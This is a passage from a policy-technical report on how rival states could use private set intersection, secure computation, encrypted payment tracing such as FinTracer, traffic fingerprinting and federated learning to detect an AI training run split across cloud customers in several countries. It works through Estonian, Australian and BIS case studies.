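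*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes another way to group records, used in a study of Estonian government data. The nodes shuffled the rows so that nobody could trace them, then encrypted the match keys inside the computation. If the nodes of A, B and C did this with an encryption key that none of them knew, they could reveal the encrypted match keys and look for equal ones. But they would also see how many customers appear in one, two or three registers, and officials would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

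*Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) uses a collector that has no data of its own. Each authority encrypts its amounts in advance, and the collector can decrypt them only for customers who appear in every list. The collector doesn't learn the names, but it would see that some customer had used 40, 35 and 30 units, which is more than a threshold test needs to reveal. The method would also miss customers with computing in only two countries.

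### Who should run the nodes

The nodes do not have to belong to the authorities that supply the data. Any number of countries can send shares to the same three nodes, so twenty countries could avoid running 190 separate pairwise matches. But they would have to trust the nodes' hosts not to collude, because the three hosts could read every register if they pooled their shares.

How many nodes can safely collude depends on the protocol. An honest-majority protocol is secure as long as fewer than half of the nodes are corrupt, so with three nodes only one can be corrupt. In the earlier example, two nodes together learned nothing because the computation involved only addition. Fast multiplication protocols for three nodes make them exchange messages that two of them could combine to learn the inputs. If A, B and C each run a node, and B and C are allies, such a protocol could expose A's whole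 register to them.

A dishonest-majority protocol protects A as long as A's own node is honest, even if all the others cheat. It is much slower, mainly because the nodes cannot rely on each other to prepare the random numbers for multiplication. It also doesn't guarantee fairness, so one authority could learn the answer and leave the others without it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can prevent this in general once half of the participants may cheat.

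For rival states, the dishonest-majority protocol looks like the better choice, because losing one yes-or-no answer does much less damage than losing an entire register. If A and B are the only parties, it is their only option, because one honest party out of two is not a majority.

Additive sharing is also fragile, because a single broken node makes the data unreadable. Threshold schemes avoid this. If any three of five shares can recover a number, the computation can survive the loss of two nodes, and two colluding hosts still learn nothing from the shares they store. But three colluding hosts can read everything, so states would again have to consider who might form an alliance.

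In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues proposed three hosts with reasons to protect the data: the tax board, which has a legal duty of secrecy; the traders' association, whose members own the data; and a government agency that maintains sensitive registers. The tax board and the traders are unlikely to conspire against the traders' interests. An international scheme could look for a similar mix, though two hosts from one country may answer to the same government even if they appear independent.

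Running a node also gives the host a veto. In the Estonian student study, the finance ministry's IT centre ran one of the three nodes and could end the analysis by switching it off. The education ministry supplied data but had no node, so it relied on a contract in which the hosts promised to compute only the agreed functions, not to collude, and to delete the data by a set date. A state that cannot enforce such a contract will probably insist on hosting a node.

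The veto also helps enforce query budgets. In the tax-fraud design, the other hosts can refuse to take part if the tax board asks too many questions. A, B and C could likewise stop each other from running extra threshold tests. But they could not see whether A had changed its own figure between two permitted runs, and no form of secret sharing shows whether the figure was true.

### What distance does to the running time

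Suppose a comparison takes ten rounds. Between nodes in the same building, a round might take half a millisecond, so the comparison takes five milliseconds. Between continents, a round might take 100 milliseconds, so the comparison takes a second. At that speed, the nodes would need a little over a day to check the 88,000 rows of the invented table one after another.

The nodes can avoid most of this delay by checking all the rows at once, because one message can carry the data for all 88,000 comparisons. The ten rounds then take a second in total. Each comparison needs roughly 400 binary multiplications, and an efficient three-node protocol sends three bits for each multiplication. The nodes would therefore exchange about 13 MB, which takes another second at 100 Mbit/s. Sorting the table would add rounds and data, and malicious security or tolerating a dishonest majority would slow the computation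 further, but there should still be plenty of time for a quarterly match.

In the Estonian student study, the software did not group its messages well, so it ran much slower over the internet than on a local network. In a laboratory, with all the nodes on a local network, preparing 16.2 million artificial tax records and 831,424 education records took 60 hours. Preparing the real data over the public internet took 384 hours, although there were about a third fewer tax records. The step that added up monthly incomes took 222 hours, up from 18 in the laboratory.

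Distance was probably not the only cause, as two of the real nodes were virtual machines with just two processor cores. Bogdanov and colleagues also found that the program handled many small groups inefficiently and left much of the network capacity unused. They expected that more parallel processing could make the two slowest steps up to ten times faster. During the study, one host moved its server closer to the others to reduce delays. All three hosts were Estonian, so nodes in A, B and C could be much farther apart.

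Better software seems able to cope with such distances. Siim (2016), in *Sharemind*, reports a fraud analysis of 100 million tax records on nodes on several continents, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. The short abstract gives no running time. Siim worked for Cybernetica, the Estonian company that develops the Sharemind MPC system, and the other Estonian figures also come from Cybernetica's researchers, so an authority would benefit from repeating such a test independently.

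### Estonia's tax and education records

Governments have used MPC in several projects, but few have used it more than once. Estonia's linking of tax and education records comes closest to routine use.

The 2015 study investigated whether information technology (IT) students were dropping out because they already had jobs. Tax secrecy would normally have prevented researchers from linking individual incomes to student records, so the tax board and the education ministry split 10.5 million tax records and 623,361 education records into shares, which three Sharemind nodes linked and analysed. The statisticians received only aggregate results. They found that about a fifth of the IT students graduated, but IT students did not work more during their bachelor's degrees than other students.

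The statisticians also ran a conventional version of the study, in which they removed people whose education records were too distinctive. This shrank the sample by 10 to 30 per cent and distorted the results, while the MPC version could include everyone.

The data were hard to work with because nobody could look at them. An error in handling missing values made most students appear to have no income. Correcting it took about six days of computation, and then another eight because the analyst used the old program by mistake. Another error produced graphs that looked plausible, and by the time the statisticians noticed it, they could not repeat all the work before the nodes went offline. The nodes also needed about 25 restarts, each of which could take a working day because three organisations had to coordinate it.

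The legal preparation took months. Estonia's data protection authority decided that the study did not process personal data and needed no permission. The study's computation output only statistics, so a system that names customers could not count on the same decision. The finance ministry's IT centre also reviewed the source code, but it lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography and relied on academic peer review for that. A state might be reluctant to do the same with a rival's software.

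The study also avoided one of the problems A and B would face. To keep the computation manageable, the education ministry sent the tax board the identity numbers of all the students in the study, without using MPC. Two domestic agencies could cover this with a separate contract, but the same step between A and B would disclose an entire register before the protected computation began.

Researchers have since used Sharemind to link Estonian education and tax records again. Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely* describes a study that compared employment among former pupils with special educational needs who had attended general schools and those who had attended special schools. Each study is still a separate project rather than part of a permanent service.

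### The tax-fraud prototype

Estonia's other well-documented trial did not lead to a working system. In 2013 the government wanted companies to report their invoices so that it could compare each company's declared sales with its customers' declared purchases. The president blocked the law, partly because the database would have contained almost all of the country's business secrets.

Bogdanov and colleagues then built a prototype that made the comparison in shares and showed the tax board only which companies looked suspicious. Developers with no special training in cryptography completed it in 3.5 person-months. The task resembles matching cloud registers, because two parties report the same relationship and the authority wants to see only the cases that break a rule.

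The tests used artificial data on three servers in a local network. The researchers estimated from these tests that processing a month's 50 million transactions would take ten days on hardware costing about €20,000. The tax board's existing process took three days. The board was not much concerned about the hardware cost, but its risk analysts objected to sharing their detection methods with the other hosts, which would be necessary because hosts have to know what their nodes are computing.

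The president later accepted a revised law, and the tax board went ahead with an unencrypted system. A, B and C could probably agree openly on a simple FLOP threshold. But if one of them wanted to search for customers by criteria from its intelligence service, it would face the same objection as the Estonian analysts.

### Satellites and cross-border statistics

The closest parallel between states is calculating whether two satellites might collide. Operators need precise orbits to do this, but the orbits can be commercially or militarily sensitive. An MPC system can reveal the probability of a collision without revealing the orbits.

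Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, designed a protocol for two satellite operators that needs neither a third node nor an honest majority. They proved it secure for semi-honest operators and explained how to add authentication codes that enforce honest behaviour. The protocol computed a complicated double integral in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. Adding three numbers and checking a threshold takes far less computation.

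Cybernetica published its own prototype in 2015. According to *Decade of Advancement* (Valdma and Veskus, 2025), ShareSat, a project funded by the European Space Agency, is now developing it further. The system uses three nodes and reveals which objects are at risk, the probability of a collision and the time of closest approach. Calculating in shares need not make the answer imprecise. Varkel replaced the system's straight-line method of estimating positions between two measurements with one that uses six measurements, which cut the average error from 15 km to 3 cm.

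The method is still not routine after a decade of work. In October 2025, Cybernetica (2025) described ShareSat as validated in a laboratory and was looking for a collision-avoidance service to integrate it. When the project began, Dan Bogdanov, the company's chief scientist, said its challenges included building international trust as well as the technical work.

Statistical offices are at a similar stage. For Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, Cybernetica has specified JOCONDE, a system that would let organisations calculate joint statistics without access to each other's data. The project produced a full design and a small prototype, but not a working service. The UN PET Lab, which the United Nations launched in 2022 with several national statistical offices, began with trade figures that were already public. That is a sensible way to test the software, but it doesn't show whether governments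 would trust it with confidential data.

The longest-running use of MPC that Bogdanov and colleagues mention in their student study is commercial. Danish farmers have used it since 2008 in auctions of contracts to supply sugar beet. The auction handles far less data than the Estonian study and performs a much simpler calculation, but the participants have a reason to repeat it. A quarterly check of cloud customers against one fixed threshold would be more like that auction than like a one-off research project.

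## Linking training runs that appear under different customers

PSI and MPC can link two records only if the records have something in common. Suppose the invented developer rents computing in A, B and C through three separate companies, with different names, registration numbers and bank accounts. A PSI protocol would correctly report that the registers share no such customer. An MPC protocol would reveal nothing, because it would compare the 40, 35 and 30 units with the threshold of 100 separately.

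Looser matching rules can't fix this, because the names are not variants of each other. Grouping customers by owner helps only if the records list the same owner. Under the American proposal, records would list only owners who hold at least 25 per cent or exercise substantial control, so five investors with 20 per cent each could own all three companies without appearing in any record.

The authorities therefore need other evidence to establish both that the companies are affiliated and that their machines are training one model. Either can be true without the other, since a corporate group may own two laboratories with separate projects, and two independent companies may train a model jointly.

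### What could connect the companies

| Evidence | Who holds it | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner | Company registers, and providers where the law makes them ask | An investor with shares in many AI firms |
| Same payer | Banks; a provider sees only the account that pays its bill | A lender or fund that finances many firms |
| Same staff accounts | Providers | A contractor who runs clusters for several clients |
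| Model files moving between sites | Providers see size, time and often the address; the customer knows the content | Backups, or a public dataset |
| Coordinated traffic or timing | Providers and network operators | New chips that went on sale to everyone that week |

A shared majority owner is strong evidence that the same people control two companies. Small shareholdings in common are much weaker evidence, and an owner who wants to stay hidden can put someone else's name on the register.

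Money is harder to hide at this scale. If a chip-hour costs $2, the three companies owe their providers about $104 million, $91 million and $78 million. A new company without customers cannot earn that much, so someone else must be supplying the money. The providers' billing data won't show who, because each company pays from its own account. Only the banks hold the records that show the common payer funding those accounts.

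Staff accounts are the easiest of these to compare with the tools already described. If the same engineer starts jobs for all three companies, A and B can find the overlap by running PSI on the internet addresses, devices and telephone numbers that providers record, instead of on company names. With 20 identifiers per customer, they would enter 1.6 million items, which one processor core can compare in roughly three to five minutes. But a whole office building may share an internet address, so a match on a personal device or telephone number is far stronger evidence.

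### What the machines have to send each other

Sites that train one model have to exchange data, and the amount depends mainly on whether they train at the same time. Suppose the developer's model has 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns from 35 trillion tokens (fragments of words). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives the developer's total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

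If the sites take turns training the model, each sends the next a saved copy of the model and its training state. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at 14 bytes per parameter, the copy is 7 TB and takes about an hour and a half to send over a 10 Gbit/s connection. An official looking through three months of traffic could easily miss the transfer.

If the sites train simultaneously, they have to keep combining what each has learned, which in ordinary training happens after every step. An update with two bytes per parameter is 1 TB, so with ten-second steps each site would have to send 800 Gbit/s continuously.

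Researchers have cut this requirement sharply. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging an update. In tests with eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, also compresses the updates and sends them in parts, which lowers peak traffic. The table applies these savings to a much larger model, but the experiments used models of a few billion parameters or fewer.

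| Invented example, 500 billion parameters | Each site sends | Average rate | Total over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update after every step | 1 TB every 10 seconds | 800 Gbit/s | 778,000 TB |
| Update after 500 steps | 1 TB every 83 minutes | 1.6 Gbit/s | 1,560 TB |
| The same, compressed to a quarter | 0.25 TB every 83 minutes | 0.4 Gbit/s | 390 TB |
| One handover between sites | 7 TB once | – | 7 TB |

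Traffic of 800 Gbit/s would be conspicuous almost anywhere, but 1.6 Gbit/s would not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 Gbit/s as typical for a single link at the edge of a data centre, so the update would use less than two per cent of one link. The timing may be more revealing than the volume, since three sites would each send 1 TB every 83 minutes. Sending the update in parts would make that pattern harder to detect.

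Timing alone produces too many coincidental matches. The 100 largest customers in A and the 60 largest in B form 6,000 pairs. If their training runs start at random through the year, about 115 pairs will start in the same week. Timing is more useful for ruling out a link, because a cluster that was idle throughout the suspected run did not take part in it.

### Following a link with encrypted tags

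The closest working method for finding such hidden links comes from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence unit and anti-money-laundering regulator. Criminals move money through accounts at several banks because each bank sees only the payments that it sends or receives. Brand, Ivey-Law and Churchill, in *FinTracer*, describe an algorithm that follows the money from bank to bank without pooling the banks' data:

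1. AUSTRAC creates a pair of keys. It gives the banks the public key, which can only encrypt, and keeps the private key. It also sends a query that defines the starting accounts, the payments to follow, the accounts it hopes to find and the maximum number of steps.
2. Each bank attaches an encrypted 1, called a tag, to every starting account it holds. All other accounts count as 0.
3. For each payment that fits the query, the payer's bank passes the payer's tag to the recipient's bank. The recipient's bank adds up the tags that arrive for each account, which homomorphic encryption lets it do without reading them.
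4. The banks repeat this for the agreed number of steps and keep a running total for each account.
5. The banks disguise and shuffle the totals of the accounts that AUSTRAC hopes to find, and send them to AUSTRAC. It decrypts them and tells each bank which ones are not zero. The banks then name those accounts.

Before a bank passes on a tag, it adds a newly encrypted 0. This changes the encrypted text but not the value, so the next bank cannot recognise a tag it has seen before. The disguise in the last step is a random multiplier, as in the polynomial version of PSI, so AUSTRAC learns that a link exists but not how many routes the money took. The banks also mix in false zeros, with differential privacy, to hide the exact number of accounts they checked.

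In the invented example, one payer funds the three companies. It pays Company 1 in A directly. It pays Company 2 in B both directly and through a holding company, which also pays Company 3 in C. The authorities ask the banks to start at the payer, follow payments of over $10 million for two steps, and look for accounts that have paid a cloud provider at least $50 million. They exclude payments to cloud providers from the trail because otherwise the tags would spread to everyone the providers pay.

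| Invented example: running totals, readable here but encrypted in use | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Large cloud bill? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer (bank in A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Company 1 (bank in A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Holding company (bank in B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Company 2 (bank in B) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Company 3 (bank in C) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
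| Unrelated firm (bank in C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

Company 2's tag ends at 2 because the money reached it by two routes. Company 3 gets its tag only in the second step, so a one-step query would have missed it. If the bank in C fills in an encrypted 0 for the unrelated firm, it handles tags for both that firm and Company 3, and cannot tell which of them is linked to the payer until the result comes back.

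In Australia, AUSTRAC can hold the private key because it is the only authority involved. Among A, B and C, whoever held the key could read any tag it obtained. ElGamal, the encryption scheme that FinTracer uses, allows the three authorities to split the key so that all three must take part to decrypt a tag. Splitting the key seems essential for rival states.

### When the payer is unknown

The example starts at the payer, but A is more likely to suspect Company 1 without knowing who funds it. The authorities could first trace the money back one step, which would tag the payer, and then forward two steps, which would reach the other companies. Brand, Churchill and Friedrich point out in *Nonlinear computations on FinTracer tags* that a run can start from tags that are still encrypted. The second run could therefore use the output of the first without anyone learning who funds Company 1.

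The same follow-up paper extends the algorithm to combine different links. The original can only add tags, so it can find accounts that have one link or another but cannot require both. The extension computes an encrypted "and". In the paper's main example, an investigator looks for an account that received funnelled cash and whose owner is a known associate of a person of interest. Regulators could similarly look for cloud customers that share both a funder and an administrator with Company 1. An investment fund may finance 40 AI firms, but the same engineer is much less likely to run their clusters as well.

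### What AUSTRAC tested

AUSTRAC's researchers tested FinTracer on randomly generated networks the size of Australia's banking system, which they estimated at about 134 million accounts and 268 million transactions a month. Four rented cloud computers represented the four major banks, each using one processor core and one graphics chip.

The time for one step grew in proportion to the number of links. A step took less than a second with 11,000 links, about 69 seconds with 9.6 million, and roughly 600 seconds at full size, with about 87 million links passing through each bank. Starting the query from a million accounts instead of 100 hardly changed the time. Reading the results for 100 target accounts took a tenth of a second. Each full-size step moved 32 GB of encrypted tags. Brand and colleagues say a more compact format could have cut this to a quarter.

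They also ran the system on real Australian transaction data to check that it could find actual financial crime, but don't give the dataset's size or a success rate. In their survey, Li and colleagues report that AUSTRAC tested the project in a simulated federation, with a sample of real data covering more than 100 million accounts. That figure is suspiciously close to the 134 million accounts in the artificial networks. Li and colleagues may have merged the two tests, or AUSTRAC may have run a larger test on real data that the FinTracer paper does not describe. The timings are good evidence of speed, but until someone clears this up, the evidence of accuracy is little more than a statement that the method worked.

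Turning the algorithm into a service took longer. According to *fintracer and friends* (2023), a blog post by one of the two people who assembled the research team, the work began around 2018. AUSTRAC included it in the Alerting Project, which started on 1 July 2019 as part of the Fintel Alliance, AUSTRAC's partnership with banks and police. The project expanded under a federal budget grant of A$28.4 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *Australia unveils world-first “privacy preserving” fintel encryption project*.

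AUSTRAC (2021) expected to build the platform within 18 months and install it at the participating institutions over the following 18 to 24 months. But AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract 2021–22* (2022) says that the project "pivoted in 2022" to a proof of concept that would not require much staff or money from the partners and would show how they could apply the algorithm to real data. This looks like a retreat from installing it at every bank, and the reason AUSTRAC gives suggests that the banks' willingness to commit resources mattered more than computing speed.

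AUSTRAC now runs a joint analytics hub with the banks. iTnews' *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub* reports that AUSTRAC first used the hub in 2024 with the four major banks and made it a core function in the 2024–25 financial year. It is unclear whether the hub is connected to FinTracer. In one 2025 project, it analysed cash transactions that institutions had shared under legal powers, which sounds more like pooling data than searching it in encrypted form. Engineers who want to try FinTracer can start from the open-source version that Li and colleagues mention.

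### Would it work for computing?

FinTracer requires both banks to be able to decide independently whether each link in the query exists, a condition Brand and colleagues call two-sided visibility. Payments meet this condition because both banks record the payer, recipient, date, time and amount.

Cloud providers often have no such shared record. The provider in A knows Company 1 and the provider in B knows Company 2, but neither has any reason to know of the other's customer. If cloud providers replaced the banks, FinTracer would therefore have no links to follow. A workable design would keep the banks, which hold the links, and use the cloud registers only to decide which accounts to start from and which to look for. This would require banks in three countries to take part and those countries' secrecy laws to permit it, which is much more to ask than having three authorities compare registers.

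Data transfers come closer to meeting the condition. If a cluster in A sends an update straight to one in B, both providers may log the same two addresses, the same time and nearly the same volume. The authorities could then treat the transfer as a link, or run PSI on the logs. But if the data pass through a storage service, A's provider sees only the upload to the service and B's only the download from it. The service would have to join the scheme for the authorities to match the two.

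The method also needs one or more starting accounts, but these don't have to belong to a named suspect. In the Australian example, the query starts from every account that received payments from the National Disability Insurance Scheme, a frequent target of fraud. But a total does not show which starting account a tag came from. If the authorities started from A's 100 largest cloud customers at once, they would learn only that Company 2 has a link to at least one of them.

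They could run a separate query for each of the 100. At three steps per query and ten minutes per step, this would take 50 hours, which is acceptable once a quarter. The larger problem is that each query can expose harmless financial relationships. FinTracer partly limits this by letting a bank replace a tag with an encrypted 0 at an account it knows to be innocuous, and by letting participants stop a query that matches too many accounts. Project Aurora instead uses machine learning to look for suspicious patterns across payment networks.

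The query could also tip off the suspect. In the basic version the banks see the query, so if it names Company 1, every bank learns that somebody is investigating that company. Li and colleagues say that FinTracer can start from suspects without disclosing who they are, and the encrypted starting tags in the follow-up paper are one way to do this.

The hardest part to transfer is the trust that Australian banks and their regulator can assume. FinTracer does not prevent AUSTRAC from colluding with one bank to learn about payments at another, or a bank from reporting false information. Brand and colleagues consider these risks tolerable because AUSTRAC is a government agency and regulates the banks. Among A, B and C, each authority has domestic banks that answer to it, so the other two would fear collusion between that authority and its banks. Splitting the private key would remove the simplest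 form of that attack, but it would not stop a bank from reporting false payment records.

### Fingerprinting all traffic at a cluster

Cloud providers lack a shared record of data transfers, which a June 2026 proposal by Cankaya and colleagues would create. A "Secure Gateway Device" on the connections between an AI data centre's cluster and the outside world would compute a hash, or fingerprint, of the content of every message entering or leaving. It would send only the hashes to an outside auditor, while the operator kept the original data. The auditor could later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing them to the auditor.

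The device would also rewrite the parts of each message where an operator could hide information, such as spare header fields and exact timing. The design avoids any processor that both sides have to trust. For instance, a passive optical splitter lets the operator see everything sent to the auditor, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. This is useful for rival states, which would struggle to agree on whose chip to trust.

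The device's most useful feature for linking split training runs is that it counts links between a company's own data centres as outside traffic. It would therefore fingerprint updates travelling between sites even if they never touched the public internet. An authority that later found that two clusters had the same payer could ask what they had sent during the months in question. Random checks would make false answers risky. If 0.1 per cent of the operator's records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

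Authorities could also compare the hashes from two clusters, though Cankaya and colleagues present the system as a check on a single site. An update that travels from A to B unchanged would produce the same hashes at both ends if both devices cut it into the same pieces. A 1 TB update cut into 1,500-byte pieces would produce 667 million hashes. To reduce the number, both authorities could keep only hashes that begin with 20 binary zeros, about one in a million. This rule would select the same hashes on both sides, about 640 per update, which is few enough for a very quick PSI run.

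These hashes would also resist the dictionary attack that defeats hashed company names, because nobody can guess 1,500 bytes of a model update, though an attacker could guess the contents of a public file. Two unrelated clusters that download the same public dataset would also produce thousands of matches, so the authorities would need to remove known files first. If anyone re-encoded the data between the two sites, the hashes would no longer match.

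The device is still a design. Its inventors expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed it for clusters that run a finished model for customers, not for clusters that exchange training updates. The operator would have to store everything it might need to produce later. For the hypothetical developer, updates every 500 steps would add about 3,100 TB per site over 90 days, enough to fill about 160 hard drives of 20 TB each. This storage would cost very little compared with a computing bill of around $100 million.

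Access is likely to be a greater obstacle than storage. The scheme only works if inspectors physically monitor the site to make sure no cable or transmitter bypasses the device, and each country would have to allow this at its largest data centres. Baker and colleagues expect technical checks like this to remain open to circumvention until much more research has been done. They regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use now, although their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A run split between three companies is vulnerable to whistleblowers however well it is encrypted, because engineers at several sites have to get one model to train, and some of them will know they are working on the same one.

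## Learning patterns jointly: federated analytics and Project Aurora

FinTracer needs at least one account to start from. Without a suspect, A, B and C would have to search for customers whose behaviour looks like hidden joint training, and each authority may have seen too few customers to recognise it. Federated analytics would let them combine what they have learned while the records stay in each country. Its simplest form is a joint count. A more ambitious form is federated learning, in which several parties train one model. Project Aurora tested this on simulated money laundering in 2023.

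### Counting without pooling

In a federated count, each party counts something in its own data and a server adds up the results. If A has 100 customers above 10²⁵ FLOP, B has 60 and C has 20, the total is 180. That is the number of records, which may be higher than the number of distinct customers. The invented developer is in all three registers, so the total includes it three times. The authorities would need a matching method such as PSI to remove the duplicates.

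A count is still an easy way to find out how common a problem might be. The authorities could each count their customers in bands of computing used, then add up the counts for each band. An unusually large number of customers just below 10²⁶ FLOP would suggest that some are avoiding the threshold. The counts would not expose the developer, which has used at most 40 per cent of the threshold in any one country.

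The server in this example receives each country's figure, which the authorities may want to hide. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum to the server. Each pair of authorities agrees on a random number, called a mask. One authority adds the mask to its figure, and the other subtracts it from its own. Here A and B agree on 417, A and C on 265, and B and C on 583.

| Invented example, modulo 1,000 | True count | Masks | Sent to the server |
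|---|---|---|---|
| Authority A | 100 | + 417 + 265 | 782 |
| Authority B | 60 | − 417 + 583 | 226 |
| Authority C | 20 | − 265 − 583 | 172 |
| Sum | 180 | 0 | 180 |

The three messages add up to 1,180, which is 180 modulo 1,000. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Secret sharing gives the same result but needs several nodes that do not collude. Secure aggregation needs only one server, and each pair can generate millions of masks from one short key, so it suits the long lists of numbers that make up a machine-learning model.

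If a participant's connection drops, the sum is wrong. Without C's message, the server gets 782 + 226 = 1,008, which reduces to 8 instead of 160. A and B could fix this by revealing the masks they shared with C. But if C's message was only late, the server could then remove the masks from it and read C's count. A protocol that Google researchers published in 2017 solves this problem by giving each participant a second mask of its own. The other participants help the server remove either that mask or the shared ones, but never both.

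Google designed the protocol for large numbers of mobile phones, where one phone's contribution is hidden in the total. Three countries get much less protection, because any two that share their figures with each other can subtract them from the sum to get the third's.

### A round of federated learning

A model of the kind the authorities might train is a list of numbers, called weights, that turn a customer's record into a score. One weight might determine how much a sudden jump in rented chips raises suspicion. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) describes how several parties can adjust such weights together:

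1. A server chooses the participants and sends them the current model.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own records, which changes the weights.
3. Each sends its changes, called an update, back to the server.
4. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round.

Servers usually combine updates by averaging them in proportion to the number of records behind each. Suppose the weight for a jump in chips starts at 0.50, and training raises it by 0.08 in A, 0.04 in B and 0.01 in C. With 50,000, 30,000 and 8,000 records, the average change is

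(50,000 × 0.08 + 30,000 × 0.04 + 8,000 × 0.01) / 88,000 = 0.06,

so the new weight is 0.56. With secure aggregation, each authority multiplies its change by its number of records and masks the product, and the server sees only the total of 5,280.

C supplies nine per cent of the records, so a warning sign that occurs only in C will barely affect the model. The traffic is manageable. A model with a million four-byte weights produces updates of 4 MB, so each authority would send and receive about 800 MB in total over 100 rounds.

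After training, each authority runs the model on its own register. The model has learned from all three countries' data, but it scores a customer in A using only A's information about that customer.

### What an update gives away

The records stay at home, but an update can contain enough information to reconstruct them. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each field of a record by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. If the model gives a record the probability p and the correct answer is y (1 for suspicious, 0 for innocent), one training step changes

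- each weight by s × (y − p) × the value of its field;
- the constant by s × (y − p),

where s is a small step size. Dividing the change in a weight by the change in the constant therefore gives the value of the field.

Suppose A trains on one customer it knows to be suspicious, with 24,000 chips, 90 days of use and two bank accounts. The model counts chips in thousands and starts with a probability of 0.5, and the step size is 0.01. The three weights change by 0.12, 0.45 and 0.01, and the constant changes by 0.005. The server recovers the whole record by dividing each weight's change by the constant's change, which gives 24, 90 and 2.

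When a step uses many records, this division gives only a blend of them. Attackers then invent some records, calculate the update these would have produced, and adjust the records until the calculated update resembles the real one. Researchers at MIT recovered images and text this way in 2019. In 2023, a group at ETH Zurich extended the attack to tables, the format of customer registers, and recovered much of the data from batches of 128 records. But the danger depends on the set-up. In 2021, researchers at Princeton found that leading attacks on images had assumed the attacker knew details that participants need not disclose, and that the attacks became much weaker without those details.

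The leak is worse when examples are scarce. If A has one confirmed case of hidden joint training among 50,000 customers, its engineers will probably give that case extra weight so the model does not ignore it. A's update would then largely reflect the one customer A most wants to keep secret.

Secure aggregation helps because the server no longer sees A's update separately. But Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in 2022 that a dishonest server can get around it by sending A the real model and sending B and C altered models that produce updates of zero, so the sum is A's update. Before training, the authorities can prevent this by comparing hashes of the models they have received.

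The BIS Innovation Hub recognises that attackers might reconstruct data from updates and suggests MPC and secure aggregation as remedies, but its experiment tested neither. If each authority added noise to its updates, differential privacy would provably limit what attackers could learn from them. The noise would also reduce accuracy, more so when there are fewer relevant customers.

### How Aurora simulated money laundering

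In Project Aurora, the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, worked with the software company Lucinity to find out how much more money laundering banks could detect if they analysed payments together. FATF had already called such joint analysis critical.

Real payment data is hard to obtain, so the team generated synthetic data. It covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. A statistical model first generated a network of who dealt with whom, for example as employer or shop. A simulator then generated each day's payments, including who paid whom, how much, and whether by card, cash or transfer. The team compared the result with a third party's real payment data and with published statistics.

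All 29 institutions were part of the simulation, so any account that describes them as real participants is mistaken. The error is easy to make because the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2* presentation lists "29 financial institutions" right next to the results. People from real firms such as Klarna and Mastercard did provide support or feedback.

The team hid two kinds of laundering in the data:

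- In complex layering, money leaves one account, spreads through several layers of other accounts and comes together again at the end. The amount shrinks slightly at each layer because the people who lend their accounts take a share.
- In smurfing, launderers split payments to stay below a reporting threshold.

No scheme lasted longer than 14 days.

The team compared five detection methods. The baseline was a set of fixed rules like those banks commonly use. Logistic regression, an artificial neural network and a graph neural network learned from payments labelled as criminal or legitimate. The graph network could also learn from the pattern of payments between accounts. The fifth method, isolation forest, looked for unusual behaviour without labels.

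On unprotected data, the rules found up to 25 per cent of the launderers when each institution worked alone, and the machine-learning models found more than twice as many. The graph network found about 80 per cent when it used all payments in all six countries.

### Four ways of sharing

The team then tested four arrangements with PETs. In the two central arrangements, institutions sent protected data to one server per country or to a single international server. Each institution summarised its customers' behaviour in figures such as how many people they paid and how quickly they moved money on. Before sending these figures, it added noise to them, a method called local differential privacy. It also encrypted the account identifiers. The server compared the encrypted identifiers to find accounts belonging to the same person or company, ran the model and returned its findings, which the institutions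 could decrypt.

The hybrid arrangement kept a protected pool of payments in each country and used federated learning between countries. In the fully federated arrangement, institutions pooled no payments and exchanged only model updates through a server.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fewer false alarms than siloed rules | View of laundering networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, each institution alone | Up to 25% | – | Own customers only |
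| Central pool in each country | About 60% | Close to 80% | Within one country |
| Central cross-border pool | About 75% | 80% | Across countries |
| Hybrid | About 70% | Over 75% | Within one country, but more complete |
| Fully federated | Slightly fewer than the hybrid | 40% | May miss links between institutions |

The central cross-border pool did best, scoring five percentage points below the graph network's result on unprotected data. The protection therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. But the report gives no value for ε when describing the noise, so it is unclear how much privacy the protection provided.

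The Innovation Hub advertises a threefold improvement in detection, from 25 per cent with rules to 75 per cent with machine learning on shared data. Machine learning alone more than doubled the detection rate inside single institutions, so the additional gain from sharing data was useful but considerably less than threefold.

The case for the fully federated arrangement is weaker still. It cut false alarms by 40 per cent, no better than a graph network achieved inside single institutions without sharing. Its detection rate is also uncertain. The detailed results put it slightly below the hybrid's 70 per cent, but the report's summary says the arrangement found twice as many launderers as the rules did, which would be about 50 per cent. At that rate, it would have almost no advantage over machine learning in isolation. The summary may be loosely worded, since it also describes the hybrid's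 result as "almost twice" the baseline.

### What Aurora left untested

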